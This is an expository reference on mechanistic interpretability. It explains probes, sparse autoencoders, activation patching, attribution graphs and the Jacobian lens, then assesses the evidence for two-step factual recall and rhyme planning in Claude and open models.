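# Frontier model behaviours that still lack a mechanistic account

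## What a mechanistic account is and how one is tested

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts what comes next. With this ability, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) can learn a new task from a few examples, work on a task for hours, answer questions about pictures, and sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Engineers designed the training procedure, but nobody designed the computation behind these behaviours. Training produced it in the form of billions of numerical weights, with no explanation of what they do.

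Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover the computation behind a model's behaviour. A mechanistic account of a behaviour names the internal parts that produce it, describes what each part takes in and passes on, and is supported by experiments in which changing a part changes the behaviour as the description predicts. Nobody has such an account for most of what frontier models do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They think it may widen as models grow.

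### What does not count as one

People often use three other things in place of a mechanistic account. The most common is probably a benchmark score, which records how often a model gets something right. A score cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recall a hypothetical machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, which mimics intelligence by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A large enough table would pass any test of fixed length. Barez and colleagues also point out that passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing does not show that the model lacks it.

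Another substitute is an explanation of why training produced the behaviour, such as that training rewarded it. This may well be true, and useful to anyone who wants to prevent the behaviour, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that the training objective reveals little about how a model meets it. In grokking, for example, a network apparently memorises its training examples for a long time, then switches rather suddenly to a solution that also works on examples it has never seen. The mechanism changes even though the objective and the data stay the same.

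A model asked how it reached an answer will usually give a fluent explanation, but that explanation is more output from the same network and needs explaining as much as the answer did. It could still be accurate, but it has to be checked against the model's internals. Barez and colleagues find mixed evidence for what they call the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model can report on its own internals better than an outside observer can. Among the negative results they cite, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) no better than they predicted that of other models.

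### How a transformer computes

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each. From there on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the network's layers take turns reading from it and adding to it. Write $h_0$ for the vector at the start and $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

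$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the two blocks of layer $k$ added. At any depth the vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have written so far. This helps a great deal with taking the machine apart, because one can split a sum into its terms and ask what each contributed.

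The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much the head reads from each position. The values contain the information it copies, and the head adds their weighted sum to the current position's stream.

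The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a much longer list of numbers, called neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron (the original transformer set negative values to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Much of factual recall seems to happen in these blocks. Newer models vary the details of both the attention and MLP blocks.

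After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. This whole process is one forward pass, and it produces one next-token prediction. To write a sentence, the system appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Each pass has a fixed number of steps, so any longer computation has to be spread over multiple passes. Later passes can use earlier work through the text written so far and through stored activations, which attention heads can read from earlier positions.

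### Reading what an activation contains

Activations are the numbers a network computes during a pass, and the simplest tool for reading them is the linear probe. Researchers collect activations from one layer on inputs whose property they know, such as true and false statements, and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups. The model may not use that information, because activations can retain results of earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech.

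A sensible control, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019), is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy. If the probe does almost as well on random labels, its accuracy on the real ones mostly reflects how powerful the probe is. This risk grows with the probe's complexity. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that a flexible enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model the researcher chooses.

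A probe can detect only the concepts a researcher chose to look for. Inspecting neurons one by one mostly fails to give a full inventory of what an activation represents, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Superposition is still a hypothesis, but it suggests looking for directions instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept a person can name.

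The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Training rewards it for matching the original activation and penalises it for using many directions.

Beckmann and Queloz describe the well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found with this method in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The feature became active on mentions of the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was the subject. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

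That example makes the dictionary look more reliable than it is. Leask and colleagues (2025), discussed in *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Features of the larger one also broke down into combinations of the smaller one's features. Neither should happen if there were one true list of features and the method found it. Automatic scoring of the labels doesn't settle the matter either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which such scores were high even on random structure. It seems fairer to treat a dictionary as one of several usable descriptions of the activations.

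A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation. It takes the same input as an MLP block and predicts the block's output using a few active features. Researchers can then replace the block with the transcoder and follow the computation in readable units.

### Changing the computation

Reading activations yields only correlations. To find out what a part of the model does, researchers change it while the model runs and look at the output, mainly in three ways. Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations $h$ with strength $\alpha$: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. Ablation removes a direction or a whole component, for instance by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $v$, or by replacing the component's output with zero or its average. Patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run.

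If ablating a component doesn't change a model's output, that component may still have produced the output in the intact model. Networks often have redundant pathways, so another component may take over when one is removed.

Patching is the workhorse, and an invented example shows how it goes. A model reads "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", and the experimenter scores the run by how far the logit for "Paris" exceeds the average logit of a few other cities. On the intact prompt the score is 4.0. On a corrupted prompt, with a made-up landmark in the Eiffel Tower's place, it is 0.5. The experimenter now runs the corrupted prompt once more, but at layer 15, on the last token of the landmark's name, overwrites the residual stream with the vector saved from the intact run. The score comes back up to 3.2. The share of the effect that the patch restored is

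$$\frac{3.2-0.5}{4.0-0.5}=\frac{2.7}{3.5}\approx 0.77$$

or 77%. Barez and colleagues list this ratio as counterfactual effect recovery. They warn that it becomes erratic when the intact and corrupted scores lie close together, and that it can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

The experimenter has located a cause, because much of what makes the two runs differ passes through that one vector at that layer and position. But the patch copied the whole vector at once, so the 77% is compatible with quite different algorithms. The earlier layers may have already looked up the city, in which case the vector contains "Paris". The vector may instead contain only the landmark's identity, which a later MLP block uses to look up the city. Or it may contain "French" and "tower", and several later components each contribute a little to the right answer. The missing 23% is also ambiguous, since it might come from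 another route or from an interaction between routes. The experimenter can't patch every layer in turn and add up the percentages, because layers 15 and 16 carry much the same information at that position, so patching either one may restore most of the effect.

Patching can even misidentify what represents a feature. Lin and Liu's central example is an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2024), who patched what looked like the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. They got the same change by activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace, so the effect did not identify the feature's direction.

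Lin and Liu argue more generally that validation is not identification, meaning that the size of an effect does not establish that the proposed mechanism produced it. A causal claim from patching assumes that the patched parts cover all the causal routes, that the patch has not activated a parallel circuit that is normally inactive, and that the score captures the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers they audited had a section stating such assumptions. However, the sample was hand-picked and coded by one person, and a follow-up on thirty papers used titles, abstracts and publication details, which are poor evidence of whether a paper has such a section. The argument doesn't really depend on the count, because the Makelov result is enough to show that a patching effect can mislead.

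### From parts to circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers have shown to carry out a particular computation. Finding one requires testing connections as well as components. Path patching does this by replacing only what one component sends to another. ACDC automates the process, working backwards from the output and discarding every connection whose patching barely changes the score. This takes a forward pass per connection. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass, but it has to treat the network as locally linear.

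A circuit can describe how a model handles a type of task or a single prompt. For a task, researchers average over a set of similar inputs, as Wang and colleagues (2023) did for indirect object identification (working out who received something in a sentence) in GPT-2 Small. For a single prompt, the leading tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024.

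They began with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which can write to the outputs of several later MLP blocks. They substituted it for the MLP blocks to get a replacement model. The replacement is not exact, so on each prompt they added error nodes to make up the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. They took the attention patterns from the real run and held them fixed, so the graph shows information moving between positions but does not explain why a head attended where it did. With these patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the linear path between them. Finally, they pruned the weak nodes and edges and grouped related features by hand.

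The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about the original model. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To test a hypothesis, they inhibited or swapped groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They rely mainly on the output because their interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects within those layers match the graph automatically and are not evidence for the hypothesis.

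Researchers judge a circuit by whether it is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model runs on activations from a corrupted input. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour.

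### The Jacobian lens

Recent work on frontier models often uses a lens, a tool that translates a mid-layer activation into words. The oldest, the logit lens, multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix as if the layer were the last. This works near the output but breaks down in earlier layers, where the network uses other coordinates. The tuned lens corrects for that with a learned map for each layer. Because the map is trained to match the model's final output, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

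Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and used it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some results repeated on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. It comes in two lines:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

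$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The fraction in the first line is a derivative, or Jacobian. A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly changes the final residual stream at each position $t'$ from $t$ onward. The Jacobian is a square table of numbers showing how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes in response to a small change in each coordinate at layer $\ell$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the mean over source positions, target positions and a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is a single matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and reuse.

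The second line multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, which estimates how that activation shifts the final vectors, on average. This single matrix replaces all the remaining layers. The "norm" step is the model's usual rescaling before output, $W_U$ turns the vector into a score for each token, and the softmax makes the scores comparable. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

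Averaging the Jacobian across contexts makes this more than a local sensitivity measurement. In a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes an activation's general tendency to bring up a word with the way that prompt happens to use the activation. Suppose that one direction raises the score of "lemon" by 1 in each of four contexts, and another changes it by +5, −5, +5 and −5. The second direction has the larger effect in each context, but its average effect is 0, while the first direction's is 1.

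Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, turn this into an exact statement. For a direction $v$ of unit length,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1. The lens therefore favours directions that score well on all three. A document's topic is a good candidate, unlike word type, which changes at every token, or anything whose meaning reverses when the prompt says that words mean their opposites.

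A drawback of averaging is that the average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and Ostrow and colleagues show that in four open models it does not. This is consistent with a result in the supplement to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) that the averaged vector for a token is still the steepest first-order steering direction on average across contexts, though it may not be the steepest for a given prompt.

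Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, instead interpret the lens as an approximation of the best linear prediction of the model's future outputs. The match is exact if activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are well known not to, and their own formula doesn't need this assumption. Yan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, are useful even if the Gaussian assumption fails. The approximation error grew with distance from the output, which may be why the lens fails in early layers. A small minority of position pairs also dominated the average, and keeping only the strongest 10 to 20% of positions made the lens better at reading out correct intermediate concepts.

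The lens supplies one vector per vocabulary token at each layer, called the J-lens vectors. The J-space is the set of all sparse nonnegative sums of these vectors, and the J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set. There are more tokens than dimensions, so without a limit on the number of vectors, many different sums could give the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25. They find that the J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance, but they argue that it serves as a kind of shared workspace for the model's reasoning and reports. The small share is not by itself evidence against this, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the averaging selects may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much variance.

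Researchers can also use the J-lens to edit activations. To swap one concept for another, they measure how much of each concept's J-lens vector an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits on using the lens to read activations. It can only name concepts that have a single-token name. It returns words without indicating how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong together in several ways. Readouts from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, and some later ones still make no sense.

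### Five grades of explanation

These tools support claims of very different strengths, but papers often use the same words, especially "mechanism", for claims of different strengths. No standard scale exists, so this reference uses its own working scale.

| Grade | Evidence that earns it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0: behaviour measured | A repeatable test shows that the model does it | The test may measure something else, or hold only for its own prompts |
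| 1: information readable | A probe, lens or feature recovers the relevant information and beats a control | The model may not use it; the tool may have found a correlate |
| 2: causal handle | Steering, ablation or patching changes the behaviour as predicted, and more than a random change of equal size does | The change may work through a route the model does not normally take; the steps in between remain unknown |
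| 3: circuit for given inputs | Named parts and connections account for a stated share of the behaviour on stated inputs, and interventions on the original model confirm the steps | A different circuit may fit as well; other inputs may use other parts |
| 4: general algorithm | A step-by-step procedure, tied to parts of the network, predicts successes and errors on new inputs across the whole behaviour | It may break on rare inputs, or share the work with shortcuts nobody has found |

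Each grade applies to a result on a particular model. The same behaviour can have grade 3 in a small open model and grade 1 in a frontier model, and the higher grade does not carry over without a test. Although the J-lens is derived causally, a J-lens readout gets grade 1 because it describes an activation's average effect, not its effect in the pass being studied. A successful swap in lens coordinates gets grade 2. Grade 4 is rare, and the best candidates come from tiny networks, such as those trained on modular arithmetic or the two-layer model in which induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence.

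The lower part of the scale follows Joshi and colleagues in distinguishing association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, that shows refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. The counterfactual rung concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with.

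Grades 1 and 2 match the first two rungs fairly well, but the scales differ above that. According to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a discovered circuit is still interventional evidence and does not show that the circuit is the only one that fits. The step from grade 2 to grade 3 therefore mostly adds detail, with more parts and more of the steps between them tested, rather than a new kind of certainty.

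Beckmann and Queloz's tiers, which run from features through factual connections to compact circuits, are easy to confuse with the grades. The tiers rank what a model has learned, while the grades rank what researchers have established about it. A model could well run a general algorithm that is still at grade 0 because nobody has looked for it.

Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework that is the closest thing the field has to a common standard. It has five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is whether the importance scores a method assigns match the actual effects of interventions. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. Stability is whether the finding holds when the random seed, settings or prompt wording change. Causal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity (whether the intervention leaves other behaviours unchanged).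 Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people, measured for example by how much it improves their predictions of the model's behaviour.

The five dimensions measure how well a finding holds up, while the grades classify what sort of finding it is, and it is a coincidence that there are also five grades. A grade 2 steering vector may be stable, specific and easy to use, while a grade 3 circuit may account for half the behaviour and stop working when someone rewords the prompt. Some grades do depend on the dimensions. A finding needs some causal validity to get past grade 1. Completeness starts to matter at grade 3, where the claim includes how much of the behaviour the finding explains, and a finding that fails on paraphrases cannot reach grade 4. Human interpretability has no real counterpart in the grades, though it is hard to see how anyone could check an algorithm that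 no person can follow.

Barez and colleagues admit that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis. The borders between grades have the same weakness, especially the one between a well-tested circuit and a general algorithm, because someone has to decide how many new inputs are enough. Lin and Liu's objection applies to both schemes. A circuit could do well on all five dimensions while a circuit with different parts did equally well on the same prompts.

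## Two behaviours with a partial account: two-step recall and planned rhymes

Researchers have identified steps inside the network behind two behaviours of Anthropic's Claude models, and have changed the output by changing a step. One is two-step recall, where the answer depends on a fact that the prompt never states. The other is rhyming, where a model can select a rhyme word before it writes the line that ends in it. Both accounts have major gaps, but few other behaviours of these models have an account as good, so these two are a useful standard for judging the rest.

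### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model could reach the same answer in a similar way, or through a direct association between Dallas, "capital" and Austin learned from its training text, without using Texas as an intermediate step.

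The attribution graph for this prompt contains both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of the right token. The shortcut links Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

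The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. After fixing their feature labels and groupings, they inhibited one group at a time by clamping its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" led to completions that weren't capitals. The two branches responded separately, as the graph predicted, whereas general damage to the model would have weakened all the features.

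The researchers tested the middle step more directly by swapping it. When the prompt has Oakland in place of Dallas, the model goes through California to Sacramento. The researchers took the California features from that run, turned them on in the Dallas prompt, and turned the Texas features down. Haiku answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut presumably still favoured Austin, and the altered middle step outweighed it. This doesn't show which route matters more in the unaltered model, because the researchers chose how strongly to change the features. They needed a stronger change to replace Texas with a place that isn't a US state, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

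A model that works out an intermediate result also has to avoid giving it as the answer. Another Haiku graph hints at how. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for adding 4 and 5 promote the answer "9" by default. Other features represent that the expression has a further step, and when these are active, the same addition features also feed a circuit that uses 9 to compute 27. Lindsey and colleagues call this suggestive of a general strategy, and that caution seems appropriate because the evidence is a single graph.

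The Dallas account gets grade 3 for that prompt and its close variants. This is slightly generous, since the simplified diagram has no figure for how much of the answer its paths carry. It also explains little about the lookups themselves. The link from Dallas to Texas is a single arrow between two groups of features, which doesn't explain why the model retrieved Texas rather than another association, such as a football team. Keeping attention patterns fixed can also hide steps. On a different prompt, about the opposite of "small", a crucial step in Haiku apparently worked by changing where heads attended, and the method could not trace it.

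### Swapping a spider for an ant

The J-lens allows a similar test on newer models without training a transcoder, and researchers can run it on enough prompts to measure a success rate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the lens readout at intermediate layers. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations at every token position, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

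The arithmetic of the swap is worth writing out, because it bears on the failures. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors for the source word (spider) and the target word (ant), and let $c_s$ and $c_t$ be how much of each the activation $h$ contains. Exchanging the two amounts gives

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap takes away 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 of "ant".

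Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step factual prompts, with the new concept drawn at random from the same category as the true middle step. The answer that fits the new concept became the model's top answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, swapping the middle concept, such as replacing "spider" with "ant", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This fits a model that represents the concept before it computes the answer. The "spider" vector might instead already contain some "8", so that swapping in "ant" adds a little "6" without a second lookup, but then both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

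A control tests whether the J-space is special here or whether any representation of a spider would do. It starts with a vector for each middle concept, computed without the lens. For China, for example, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations on prompts that hinted at China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this vector into its J-space component, built from 25 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component typically explained only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance.

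On 90 two-step prompts, swapping only the J-space component flipped the answer in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for plain J-lens vectors. Swapping only the remainder flipped it in 28%. Even this effect could have gone through the J-space, if later layers recomputed the new concept from the remainder and wrote it back in J-space form. When the concept's J-space coordinates were clamped to their values from the original run to block that route, the remainder swap's success rate fell to 6%.

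They conclude that the J-space component mediates the reasoning. The clamp is a slightly imprecise test of this because it also keeps the old concept in place, in the form that later layers seem to use. Some of the drop from 28% to 6% may come from the old concept competing with the new one rather than from a blocked route. The comparison between 61% and 28% is stronger evidence because it doesn't have this problem and the J-space component carries so little of the variance.

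### When the first step comes too late

A transformer runs its layers once per token, in a fixed order, so the first lookup has to finish before the layers that could do the second have run. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied cases where it finishes too late, using open models from the Llama and Pythia families and queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They found that the models worked out the middle entity (John Lennon) in early layers and the answer (Yoko Ono) in later ones. If a model identifies Lennon only after the layers that store facts about his marriage have run, no remaining layer can do the second lookup.

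They tested this idea by back-patching, copying an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and running the network from there. This gives the model a second pass through the layers it needs, with the middle entity already worked out. Back-patching corrected up to 66% of the queries that a model had got wrong. A query counted as corrected if any combination of source and destination layers produced the right answer, so the figure is probably an upper estimate of how often lateness was the whole problem. Still, the result explains how a model can store both facts and fail to combine them, which the Dallas graph can't explain.

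One arithmetic problem gives a rough idea of how much of Opus 4.5's depth a chain of steps uses. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model answers 49. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to track the intermediate values, numbering the layers from 0 (first) to 100 (last). The value 21 reached the top rank at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these depths mattered causally. At that pace a fourth step would have little room, though a model might start earlier on a longer problem.

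### The swaps that fail

The swap failed in 30% of trials on the two larger Claude models and in nearly half on Haiku 4.5. The best evidence about why comes from a related experiment, in which the prompt explicitly names the concept and asks various questions about it. For example, swapping France for China changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps made the correct new answer the top-ranked one. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

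Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was weak in the lens. They worked most reliably for countries, which were strongly present, and poorly for number words, which were weakly present. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may either handle small integers outside the J-space or represent them inside it in directions that don't line up with the vectors for number tokens.

The formula above suggests a more mundane explanation for part of the pattern. The size of the edit is proportional to $c_s - c_t$, so the swap barely changes anything when the activation contains little of the source concept. The improvement at double strength fits this explanation. But 91 of the 192 swaps failed even at double strength, and nobody has shown what the model was using in those cases.

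Two-step recall in the Claude 4.5 models is therefore at grade 2. The experiments show that intervening on the middle step can change the answer, with a known success rate, but they do not trace the components that write "spider" or the ones that turn it into 8. Gurnee and colleagues class one-step factual recall as independent of the J-space. The lens seems to detect the result passed between the two lookups but not the lookups themselves. It also leaves open what happens when the first clue is a picture, a question covered in the section on images.

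### A rabbit at the end of the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found an important part of it on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to improvise, writing the line one word at a time and not choosing a rhyme that made sense until it reached the end.

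Features for rhymes with "it" are active at that word, the last of the first line. These activate features for particular words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", at the line-break token. The "rabbit" features then activate "say rabbit" features at the position just before the rhyme, and these make the model more likely to output "rabbit".

To find which token held the plan, the researchers went one token at a time, turning down the "rabbit" and "habit" features and turning up a "green" feature from another poem. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

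They also traced the word "like", in the middle of the second line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are normally active before comparisons, so the model appears to choose "like" because the line will end in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to fit the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

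In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time, even though that word often didn't rhyme. One poem about a bot named Claude got a second line about trying to be "helpful and green". One line listed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

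The carrot couplet reaches grade 3 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the same reservation about the missing share as for Dallas. The injections across poems reach grade 2. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have planned words for which the transcoder lacked features, or it may not have planned, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

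### Planning forwards and backwards

The couplet requires the model to do two separate things, which later research calls forward planning and backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both to call something planning. Forward planning means that a model that has read $n$ tokens has an internal representation that causes it to produce a specific word or concept $t$ at some later position $n+k$, with $k>1$. Backward planning means that the same representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to $t$ and makes it fit.

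Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well have a representation of Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from saying "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which it probably doesn't, since predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital.

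Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows signs of both kinds of planning in a couplet that Gurnee and colleagues tested. After a first line in which a soldier marches into the night, the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is the evidence for backward planning, because the changed word comes before the rhyme.

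This is grade 2 evidence from one couplet, without a success rate. It is weaker than the Haiku result in one respect, because the researchers applied the swap at every position, including the one where the model chose between "coming" and "morning". The extra "light" in the activation might have favoured "morning" at that position, with no plan carried over from the start of the line. In Haiku, intervening on the "rabbit" features only at the line break changed the middle of the line.

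### Smaller open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the Claude experiments, but they can look for planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with plans that reach only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun, and it can get the article right only if it already represents "accountant".

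All five models were good at "a", the more common article. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the 14B model wrote it in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated features for "an". Switching off planning features like these hurt performance on the "an" cases, and multiplying them by five on cases the models had got wrong helped greatly, even at 4B and 8B. Boosting random features did nothing. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. There therefore seems to be a step between the noun and the article.

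On a similar task about counting animals, the smaller models produced the right number but the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so they did not fail for lack of knowledge.

Couplets were harder, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time on a set of 985 first lines covering 43 topics. The circuit in the larger Qwen-3 models looks rather different from Haiku's. These models write most of the second line with little planning. As the end approaches, "near end of line" features become active and cause attention heads to read from the end of the first line, where the rhyme's sound is represented. The heads carry this information forward, which makes a rhyming word more likely.

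Interventions supported each part of the account. In all but the smallest model, boosting the "near end of line" features made the model rhyme more than two tokens early. Suppressing them cut the rhyming rate below 20% on couplets the model had previously rhymed correctly. Redirecting the attention of five heads also reduced rhyming, but by less. The account probably merits grade 3 for Qwen-3 14B on these couplets, as an explanation of rhyming that involves little planning.

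Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning directly by turning down the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and turning up the features for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reported both kinds of planning in all 23 models they studied, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without transcoders, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines from one rhyme family, such as lines ending in "-ight", did the same for a second family, and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector. Adding this vector to a single token at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without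 steering, except in the models that rhymed worst.

### Why the papers disagree

Both teams tested Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Their tests of backward planning differ in nearly every other respect.

| | Hanna and Ameisen | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as backward planning | The plan causes a context that licenses the planned word | The plan is used to choose the words in between; it is "successful" if they make the goal more likely |
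| What they steer with | Features for rhyme sounds: old ones multiplied by −3, new ones by 7 | The whole difference between average activations, multiplied by 1.5 |
| How they test the second line | Remove its last word, keep the first line, and have the model finish it while steered to the new rhyme | Remove its last word and the first line, and have the model finish it with no steering |
| What they compare | Lines written with and without steering | The intended rhyme family and the rate at which other families turn up by chance |
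| Result | The new rhyme is about equally likely after either line | The intended family is above chance in every model |

On the looser definition, the papers' findings agree more than their conclusions do. Hanna and Ameisen also found that steering changed the words in the middle of the line. They did not count this as backward planning, because the changed words did not make the new rhyme easier to reach.

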